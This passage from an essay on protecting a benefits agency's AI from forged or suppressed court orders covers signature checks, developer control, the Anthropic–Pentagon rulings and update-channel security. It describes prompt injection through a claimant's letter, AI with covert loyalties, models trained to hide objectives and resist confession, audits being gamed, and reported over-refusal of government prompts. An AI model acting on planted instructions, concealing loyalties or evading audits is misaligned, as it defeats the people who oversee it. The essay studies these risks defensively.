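
Before certifying a judge, the issuer must confirm that the applicant is that judge, a step called enrolment. Someone with a forged identity card might collect a smart card in the judge's name without breaking into a computer or stealing a key. DigiNotar's daily comparison would not have flagged such a certificate, since the office records would match. The status service would report its status as good even under the stricter rule, and a public log would show an ordinary entry. Only the judge, or a colleague who knew the judge had not applied,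 could tell it was false.

The issuer should therefore confirm each application with the court that employs the judge, using contact details it already holds and not those on the application. It should also notify the judge separately. For a routine renewal, the judge can sign the request with the old key, which an impostor would not have. Replacing a lost card is riskier because the judge no longer has the old key to sign with, and an impostor would also claim to have lost the card. The judge could collect the replacement in person, in front of a court official who knows the judge by sight.

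## Limiting the developer's control over the checking of orders

A judge who collects a smart card in front of a colleague holds a genuine key, but the benefits agency's AI can still ignore orders signed with it. The developer trained the AI, wrote the table of who may order what and supplies every new version. If the developer decides that a particular court's orders no longer count, the payments stop even though the court's keys and certificates are still valid. The developer is therefore the root of trust in practice, however carefully the state guards its root key and its issuers.

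The agency also can't easily check the developer's work. An inspector can read a list of trust anchors line by line, but a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read that way. A customer therefore mostly learns what a model will do by trying it out. How far the agency has to rely on the weights depends on where the signatures are checked.

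### Three places for the check

The developer could train the model itself to act only on signed orders. The model would read each order and its signature as text and decide whether to obey, so a hidden instruction in a claimant's medical letter might make it skip the check. Weng and colleagues built their gate to stop this attack. The developer, or anyone else who can retrain the model, could also change which signatures it accepts, and the agency would see only that the model's weights had changed.

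An ordinary program outside the model can check signatures more reliably. Developers already run such programs for other purposes. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reports that they look for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and send those questions to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests. A program in the same position at the benefits agency could divert a court's orders, and whoever runs the server could change it without retraining anything.

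It therefore matters who runs the program. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national security users, has a monitor that gives each request a risk score. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The version for commercial customers has safeguards that can intervene while the model is working.

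The check could also run on a separate device between the AI and the bank, similar to the module that Wang and colleagues put between an AI and a car's brakes. The device would hold the trust anchors and release a payment only if the payment matched a valid order. The AI's developer could not change the device unless it was also the supplier, but the manufacturer, whoever signs the device's software, and anyone with physical access to it could.

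| Where the check runs | Who can change it | What the agency can inspect | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the weights | The model's behaviour in tests | Make the model accept or ignore any signature |
| Software around the model | Whoever supplies the program or runs the server | The program's code, if the contract allows it | The same, if it supplies or runs the program |
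| A separate device | The manufacturer, whoever signs its software, anyone who can open it | The device, its code and its trust anchors | Bias whatever the order leaves to the AI |

A separate device for checking orders is still the best choice for the benefits agency, because it stops the developer from deciding whose orders count. The developer keeps its influence over how the AI carries out those orders, which matters when an order requires judgment. If a court orders the agency to pay 400 to each of 30,000 named people, the device can compare every payment with the order. If the court instead orders the agency to reassess 30,000 claims fairly, the device can confirm that the order is genuine, but the AI decides who qualifies.

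### Whom developers tell their models to obey

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. In evidence quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the resulting principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom.

In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on Claude, and from the users of those products. Anthropic generally receives the most trust, and its official decision-making processes have the final say when these parties disagree about safety. The company bases this on its legal responsibility for Claude and claims no special wisdom. Cabinets and courts have no rank of their own, so if the benefits agency ran on Claude,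 a judge would probably count as a user.

Claude should also assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic, and doubt unverified claims that a message comes from the company. Anthropic therefore has the same difficulty as a judge in proving its identity to Claude.

Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining.

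At the benefits agency, this rule might stop a false order, but a passive AI would also stop paying everyone else. The rule protects best against a rogue employee or a sudden improper instruction. A company that wanted to abuse its position and had a few months could retrain the model, and the constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining. Anthropic also states that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a government customer needs to ask which rules its model follows.

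OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, and on four other values: harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Those boundaries outrank any customer's instruction, including a court order that a government customer passes on.

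OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A model trained in this way might well refuse an illegitimate instruction from OpenAI because it would cause harm or undermine human agency. But OpenAI sets the boundaries and does the training, and it had just shown that it can rewrite the whole document. Publishing such rules still helps customers, who can test whether a model behaves as its developer promised.

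### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 two US courts considered how much control a developer keeps over a model it has delivered. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

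That autumn the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. Both limits were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Department used the model.

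On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and told him that the Department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant declaring the company essential to national security.

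Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The personnel office, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week. If a cabinet ordered the benefits agency to stop using its AI in the same way, the courts would still hold valid keys, but the agency would have no AI to obey the orders they signed.

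The Department's technical case came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and that the military would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny, says media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

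Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. In a signed-order scheme, this arrangement would make the developer an extra keyholder with a veto. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policies.

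### What the California court found undisputed

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because cases under the two laws go to different courts. In an April filing in the Washington case, the company stated that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, it had no visibility into the model, could not technically control it and had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

In California the government ended up not disputing this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the arrangement in detail:

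- Anthropic supplies a model to the Department or one of its main contractors, and its part in the deployment ends there.
- The deployed model is static. It does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down.
- A new version has to be trained and must completely replace the old one.
- The cloud providers and the Department test each new version with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests.
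- The Department decides when to put a new version into use.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, because the company had become hostile in the press.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing first. The first law, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

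The government's own conduct also undermined its case. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier, and that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

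### Control through the next version

The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

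On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic, by its own account, builds limits into Claude to prevent actions the company doesn't want. These limits had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem promptly, according to the California court.

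The majority answered the argument about the kill switch by pointing out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). An army that never accepts a new version escapes the developer's influence but falls steadily behind. Katsas also raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

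The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Department had acted on the refusal of a contract term, not on the company's opinions. It also found that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond after the exclusion took effect. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

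Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires a deceptive, subversive act. In her view, the Act did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She wrote that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, quotes this passage and makes a similar complaint.

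Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning applies to the benefits agency whatever the statute means. A developer with a policy of refusing unlawful orders can check the cabinet, but a cabinet that can ruin the developer can remove that check without taking control of any keys. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

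On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the exclusion remains in force.

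The two courts disagreed far more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic had no access to a copy of Claude that the Department was already running, but it would decide how the next version behaved. The same is true of any developer whose customer runs the model on its own systems and needs new versions. The benefits agency is worse off than the Department because its AI runs on a foreign host's servers, and it would have to negotiate for the isolation and testing that the Department already had.

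### Secret loyalties

Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, so the Department could argue about them, plan around them or find another supplier. A customer has none of those options if the AI has a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues use the term for an AI that covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone else. The benefits agency's AI might process claims correctly for years, then start finding reasons to reject claims in opposition districts before a close election. A separate verifier would not catch this, because every order would be genuine.

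Ordinary testing is poor at finding behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. If a hidden loyalty affects a fraction q of the cases that testers try, the chance that it shows up at least once in N independent tests is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a loyalty affects one case in 100,000, the agency has a 9.5% chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. Even then, somebody has to recognise one odd decision as a sign of disloyalty and not a mistake. If the loyalty responds only to something that testers never include, such as a real election campaign, no number of tests will reveal it.

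Auditors can do better if they look inside the model and at the data used to train it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers, and did not involve loyalty to anyone. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

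*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the models secretly favour a particular country, and none confesses when asked directly. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools, and did best with those that used other models to generate a wide variety of questions. Several methods that worked well on their own did not help the investigator when it had to decide what to do with the results. Its success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model, and training a model not to confess made its hidden behaviour harder to detect.

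These results are encouraging for an auditor with good access, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted something in every model, so the investigators knew there was something to find. An auditor at the benefits agency would not know whether there was, and a determined developer could test its own model against the published methods before delivering it. A clean audit should therefore make the agency somewhat less suspicious, but it would not prove that the developer had planted nothing.

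### A verifier the customer owns

The benefits agency can remove the verifier and its table from the developer's control. It would commission the program from another company, publish the code and keep the trust anchors on its own device. The developer would supply only the model, which would receive orders after the verifier approves them. The developer could no longer make the system accept a forged order or remove a court from the list.

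Somebody at the agency would still administer the device, and the agency answers to the cabinet. Moving ownership from the developer to the executive may not, by itself, make the courts any safer. Changes to the table should therefore need the same outside consent as changes to the list of issuers.

Even if the agency owns the verifier, the developer still controls the next version of the model. The agency can copy the Department's practice of testing each version and deciding for itself when to switch. Unlike an army, it can also replay old cases. Before accepting a new version, staff could run it and the current version on 30,000 past claims and compare their decisions by district, age and type of disability. This would reveal a new version that rejected twice as many claims in opposition districts. It would miss a loyalty that takes effect only after some future event, and any fault that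 both versions share. Whether a version reaches the agency unaltered depends on the update channel.

### Several suppliers

With models from three developers, the agency could have each decide every claim separately and follow the majority. Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, and that two dishonest ones would push in the same direction. The chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is:

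3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

With three suppliers, the chance of a wrongful payment is 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single supplier, and the chance of a wrongful refusal is the same. This is why three suppliers are much better than two. If the agency had two and required both to agree before paying, the chance of a wrongful payment would fall to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one could block a rightful payment would rise to 9.75%.

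As with the keyholders, the 5% is invented and common control matters more than the number of suppliers. Three developers might use the same cloud host, depend on the same government for contracts or train their models on one another's output. A 2% chance that such a link compromises all three would raise the total from 0.7% to 2.7%. Voting also works only where the models' answers are easy to compare, as with "Pay 400" but not with a letter explaining a refusal.

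Competition between suppliers makes a customer less exposed to any one developer's refusal, but it also lets the customer buy the most compliant model. Hegseth described this effect when he told Amodei that the Department had other suppliers to choose from. If the benefits agency's cabinet picks all three suppliers, it can pick three that will never question an order, so the courts or the audit office should choose at least one.

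### Outside assessors and what developers may redact

Few government agencies could audit a frontier model themselves, but the agencies can rely on outside assessors if the developer gives those assessors enough access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

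OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

A developer's redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, and METR still published its conclusion. But readers have to trust that conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence, and a developer with something to hide could give the same reason.

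Bank examiners also have legal authority, while these assessors have access only because the companies agreed to it. The benefits agency should therefore write the assessors' access into its contract before it depends on the developer. The contract could let the developer redact the public report but require the assessors to give the courts and the audit office a complete copy in confidence. It should guarantee access to the weights and training data, since the one team in the 2025 experiment that lacked both found nothing. The assessors should also record a digest of the weights they examined, so that the agency can confirm it is running the same model. An audit of one version is weak evidence about a replacement that the developer trains a month later.

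## Securing the update channel

The benefits agency receives new models, security fixes and changes to the AI's instructions through its update channel. Anyone who can install something through that channel doesn't need to forge an order. An update can add a public key to the verifier's trust anchors, replace the verifier with one that skips a test, or delete a court from the table of who may order what. After such changes, the verifier accepts the intruder's orders and rejects the court's genuine ones. The D.C. Circuit was concerned that a developer controls each new version, but anyone else who takes over the channel gains similar power.

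An AI system receives three kinds of update:

| What changes | What a hostile update could do | Can the agency read it? | How fast can someone make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software, including the verifier and its table | Add a trust anchor or drop a court | Yes, if it has the source code | Hours or days |
| Model weights | Make the AI reject certain claimants | No, it can only test or audit the model | Usually days to months |
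| Standing instructions | Tell the AI to treat court orders as advice | Yes, they are plain text | Minutes |

Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are text the model receives before each conversation. They are the easiest of the three to inspect, but also the easiest to change quickly.

### Hostile code with a genuine signature

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 the company distributed Orion updates that carried its digital signature but contained a back door. The security firm FireEye exposed the attack that December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The United States officially linked the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access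 Vector*.

The intruders left the company's stored source code alone. They attacked the build, the step in which a computer turns source code into a program that customers can run. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a firm that helped with the investigation, describes how they did it:

1. A hidden program on the build server checked every second whether the server was building Orion.
2. When a build began, the hidden program swapped one source file for a version containing the back door. It compared digests first, because a faulty swap could have broken the build and alerted the developers.
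3. The server built Orion from the altered file.
4. The hidden program then restored the original file.

SolarWinds signed the compromised update and put it on its website. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that the company knew what was in it. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), the company's chief executive told a Senate committee that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

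In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, SolarWinds estimates that the attackers used the back door against fewer than 100 customers. Press reports often said, wrongly, that they hacked 18,000. According to Paganini (2020), in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, SolarWinds notified about 33,000 customers and told the US financial regulator that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. The company's update explains that 18,000 was the upper limit on downloads. Some customers never installed the software they downloaded, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact its controllers.

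Keeping the benefits agency's servers offline would protect less against an update that makes the AI ignore a court than against spying. Spies need a connection to get stolen data out, but the update can work without sending any data.

### Ordering a company to sign

The SolarWinds intruders had to deceive the company into signing their code, whereas a government can try to order a company to sign. On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone. It had belonged to Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. As The Intercept's *Apple Slams Order to Hack a Killer's iPhone, Inflaming Encryption Debate* (2016) points out, Pym did not tell Apple to break the phone's encryption. She wanted a new version of its operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode. The text of the order,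 published by the US Department of Justice, required three functions:

- It would bypass or disable the feature that erases the phone's data after too many wrong guesses.
- It would let the FBI submit guesses electronically.
- It would remove any delay that the software added between guesses.

The order suggested that Apple provide "a signed iPhone Software file". An iPhone will not load system software that Apple has not signed. The FBI might have found programmers to write the software, but it could not produce Apple's signature.

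The government argued that it needed the data for a terrorism investigation and was asking for help with one phone. The order required Apple to tie the software to that phone's unique identifier so that it would not run on another. Apple replied in its *Customer Letter* (2016) that the software would be a back door and, in the wrong hands, could unlock any iPhone that someone physically held. Apple later said that complying would have set a "dangerous precedent", according to Courthouse News.

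Apple's argument about precedent was probably stronger than its argument about theft. A stolen copy would have been of limited use, because changing the identifier in the file would invalidate the signature. But once Apple had written the software, it could have signed a copy for another phone with little effort, and other courts would have known that.

No court settled the argument. On 21 March, a day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and Pym withdrew her order on 29 March, according to a case summary by Choi (2017). DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016) reports that a US attorney said the government had ended the case solely because of the third party's help. JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016) reports that a judge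 refused a similar request in a separate New York case.

The government that runs the benefits agency could likewise order the developer to sign an update that removes a court from the table. A rich company that can argue its case in public might fight such an order, as Apple did, but a smaller supplier under a secrecy order might not. The agency's installer, the program that installs updates, accepts a valid signature whether or not it was forced, so it should also require a signature from a body the cabinet cannot instruct, such as the audit office.

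### Rewriting the standing instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

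The culprit is often assumed to have been an employee, but xAI did not disclose who it was, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes. The remedies suggest that the company was worried about its staff. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three:

- xAI would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
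- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for incidents that automated systems missed.

xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a set of instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. The software developer Willison could not find that line anywhere in the published history. xAI was copying its instructions to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever a new version went live.

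Other developers disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published their chatbots' instructions, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic left out the descriptions of the model's tools, and its updates to the instructions did not apply to customers who connect their own software to the model. The benefits agency would be such a customer, so it would have to control and publish its own instructions.

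Publication alone relies on the operator to publish the text it actually uses. The agency can remove that reliance by treating the instructions as software. The AI would load only a file whose digest the installer had approved, so if someone edited the live copy, the AI could not load it.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

An update system that relies on one key fails completely when someone captures that key. In 2008 an intruder used a signing system at Red Hat, a Linux distributor, to sign malicious versions of a common remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key had never left its special hardware, but it had no secure way to make customers' computers reject the signed files. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) describe this attack in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* to introduce The Update Framework, a free design that limits what each key can do.

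The design has four roles, and each has its own keys. (The 2010 version used the name "release" for what is now the snapshot role.)

- **Root** names the keys for every role and sets how many signatures each role needs.
- **Targets** signs the list of approved files, with their sizes and digests.
- **Snapshot** signs a record of which version of each targets list is current, so that nobody can mix lists from different dates.
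- **Timestamp** signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest snapshot.

At the benefits agency, the installer would check an update roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a new root file. Enough of the old root keys must have signed it, and enough of the new ones. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one three, the installer needs two from the old set and three from the new.
2. It fetches the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired or is older than the last one the installer saw.
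3. It fetches the snapshot and then the targets list, and checks the signatures, digests, version numbers and expiry dates.
4. It downloads the update and compares its digest with the one on the targets list.

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker who can intercept the installer's downloads could do with each set of keys. An attacker with enough root keys can install anything. An attacker with only the timestamp key can hide new updates until one of the other signed files expires. The targets keys alone are not enough to install a malicious file, because the snapshot and timestamp must also point to the false list.

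That last protection is weaker than it looks because a connected machine signs with the timestamp key automatically, and often with the snapshot key too. Samuel and colleagues therefore do not count on either key to stop a determined attacker. They recommend requiring several signatures for the root and targets roles, even if a small organisation can manage only two keys, both of which must sign.

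The version numbers prevent rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old release that has a genuine signature. Without them, someone could bring back a verifier with a known flaw, or a table from before the legislature gave a new court its powers. If the agency needs to return to an older program, it can openly approve that program again in a new, higher-numbered list.

Expiry dates guard against the opposite attack, in which somebody withholds a new release and keeps serving the old one. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from a software-signing project, calls this part of the design the most controversial because it addresses "a pretty narrow threat model". The threat is serious at the benefits agency, where a network operator could hold back an update that restores a court's access. An expired timestamp will reveal the interference but not deliver the update.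 The agency should keep paying claimants under the installed version and alert the courts, since otherwise anyone who blocked the timestamp could stop all payments.

The targets role can also delegate by letting another set of keys approve only certain files. The agency could let the developer approve model weights, and require the courts and the audit office to approve any change to the trust anchors or the table, so that the developer's signature would not be valid on a new table.

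| Capture | What the framework does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies one targets key | Requires more signatures | The thief can go after other keyholders |
| A network operator withholds a repair | Reveals it when the timestamp expires | The agency needs another way to get the repair |
| Someone serves an old release | Rejects the lower version number | An administrator may be able to bypass the installer |
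| The developer drops a court from the table | Rejects the developer's signature for that file | The developer still supplies the weights |
| A government orders the developer to sign | Requires an independent signature, if the agency has set this up | The government can put pressure on the other signer |
| An intruder alters the build | Nothing, if the signers approve the result | The hostile code arrives with valid signatures |

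The last row describes SolarWinds. Samuel and colleagues assume that developers' internal processes are secure, and their design does not address attacks on them. They also treat the ability to get any chosen file signed as equivalent to having the key. Extra signatures therefore help only if the additional signers examine the update themselves instead of approving whatever digest the developer sends them.

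The Update Framework also cannot repair itself once an attacker controls enough root keys. Its operators must then deliver a new root file by some other route, and its specification advises them to assume that the attacker has taken over the affected machines. For the benefits agency, this could mean rebuilding the verifier from clean equipment while officials from the courts and the audit office watch.

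### Checking what the signers approved

A signer can examine an update properly only if the program in front of them matches the source code that people have reviewed. A reproducible build lets them check this. The developer fixes every detail that might vary, such as tool versions and embedded dates, so that anyone who builds the same source code gets an identical file. Several organisations can then build the update independently and compare digests. If the intruders have altered one build server, its digest will differ from the others.

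Ramakrishna promised the Senate committee reproducible builds from several independent systems. SolarWinds later reported that it was building its software in three separate environments, with different login credentials for each, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. But SolarWinds owns all three, so they offer little protection against the company's own management or a government that can give it orders. The benefits agency should have an outside body, perhaps the audit office or a university, do at least one build.

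Matching builds show only that the program came from the source code. If the developer puts a back door in the source code, every builder will reproduce it, and a tampered compiler that all the builders share could add one to every build. Somebody still has to read the code, which is realistic for a small verifier and much harder for all the software that runs around the model.

Reproducible builds do not yet offer a practical check on model weights. Repeating the training of a large model could be very expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations across many chips can produce different weights. Assessors can use the digest they record to identify the weights, but not to verify that the weights came only from the training data and methods the developer described.

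A public log of releases can also expose a developer who sends one customer a special version. The log would work like Certificate Transparency, but it would list a digest of each release instead of certificates, and the installer would reject any release not in the log. If Apple's phones had required such a log in 2016, an operating system made for a single iPhone would have appeared as an extra entry. People would not have known what that version did, but they could have asked why it was there.

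The log reveals less when a product has only one customer, because every release is then a version made for that customer. The benefits agency should therefore use the same model weights as other customers where it can, and keep its own rules in separate files that outsiders can read. Its standing instructions should also be in the log. If the installer refuses any instructions that aren't logged, their publication doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it.

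### How long to wait

The agency could avoid hostile updates by refusing all updates. Its rules would stay exactly as the legislature approved them, but its flaws would also remain, and attackers would have years to find them. A computer that refused every update in 2011 would have kept trusting DigiNotar. The FBI's outside helper also got into a device without the manufacturer's signature.

A compromise is to hold each update for a fixed time in the hope that somebody discovers a problem. SolarWinds suggests that a short wait achieves little by itself. The company signed one of the infected files on 24 March 2020, and FireEye published its discovery 264 days later. If the chance of discovery had been 1 in 264 each day, a 14-day wait would have caught the back door with a probability of:

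1 − (1 − 1/264)¹⁴ ≈ 0.05

That is about 5%. Suppose the same update also fixes a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting each day. Over 14 days, their chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. The 1% is invented and SolarWinds is only one case, but a passive delay can easily do more harm than good. The delay also helps only if other customers install the update first and discover the problem.

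A trial run might not have helped either, because the back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and stopped if it detected certain security tools. The waiting time is useful only if people spend it on checks that hostile code cannot easily evade, such as rebuilding the program from source.

The right delay therefore depends on the update. Trust anchors, the table and the standing instructions should rarely change, so the agency can require several approvals and weeks of public notice. New weights can wait until the assessors have finished and staff have replayed the 30,000 old claims. Security repairs to the surrounding software are often urgent, so the agency could let two keyholders from different bodies approve one immediately. Delegation would limit their keys to that software's files, and the approval would expire after 14 days unless the full group confirmed it.

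This fast route is safe only if the surrounding software cannot alter the verifier, which is another reason to keep the verifier on a separate device. If the verifier itself has a serious flaw, two people could suspend new orders for a few days, but they should not be able to replace the verifier overnight. Existing payments would continue while the full group examines the repair.

A suspension also blocks the courts, so a cabinet could falsely claim a flaw to gain time. The courts should be able to end the suspension early, and it should expire automatically if the full group does not act. The group needs some spare members, and the cabinet should not be able to appoint enough of them to block a repair.

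## Limiting the power to revoke keys

A cabinet that can't get a hostile update past the installer can still block a judge's orders by having an issuer revoke the judge's certificate. This requires no forged order or software change, and the verifier is working as designed when it rejects the judge's orders. Someone has to be able to revoke certificates, because smart cards get stolen. The benefits agency has to decide who can revoke them, how quickly a revocation takes effect and who can reverse it.

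### Lists, live checks and short lifetimes

A verifier can check for revocation by downloading the authority's signed list or by querying the authority's server about a single certificate when needed. The web now relies mainly on lists. According to the CA/Browser Forum's revision history, issuers of website certificates have had to publish these lists since March 2024, while offering live checks is optional.

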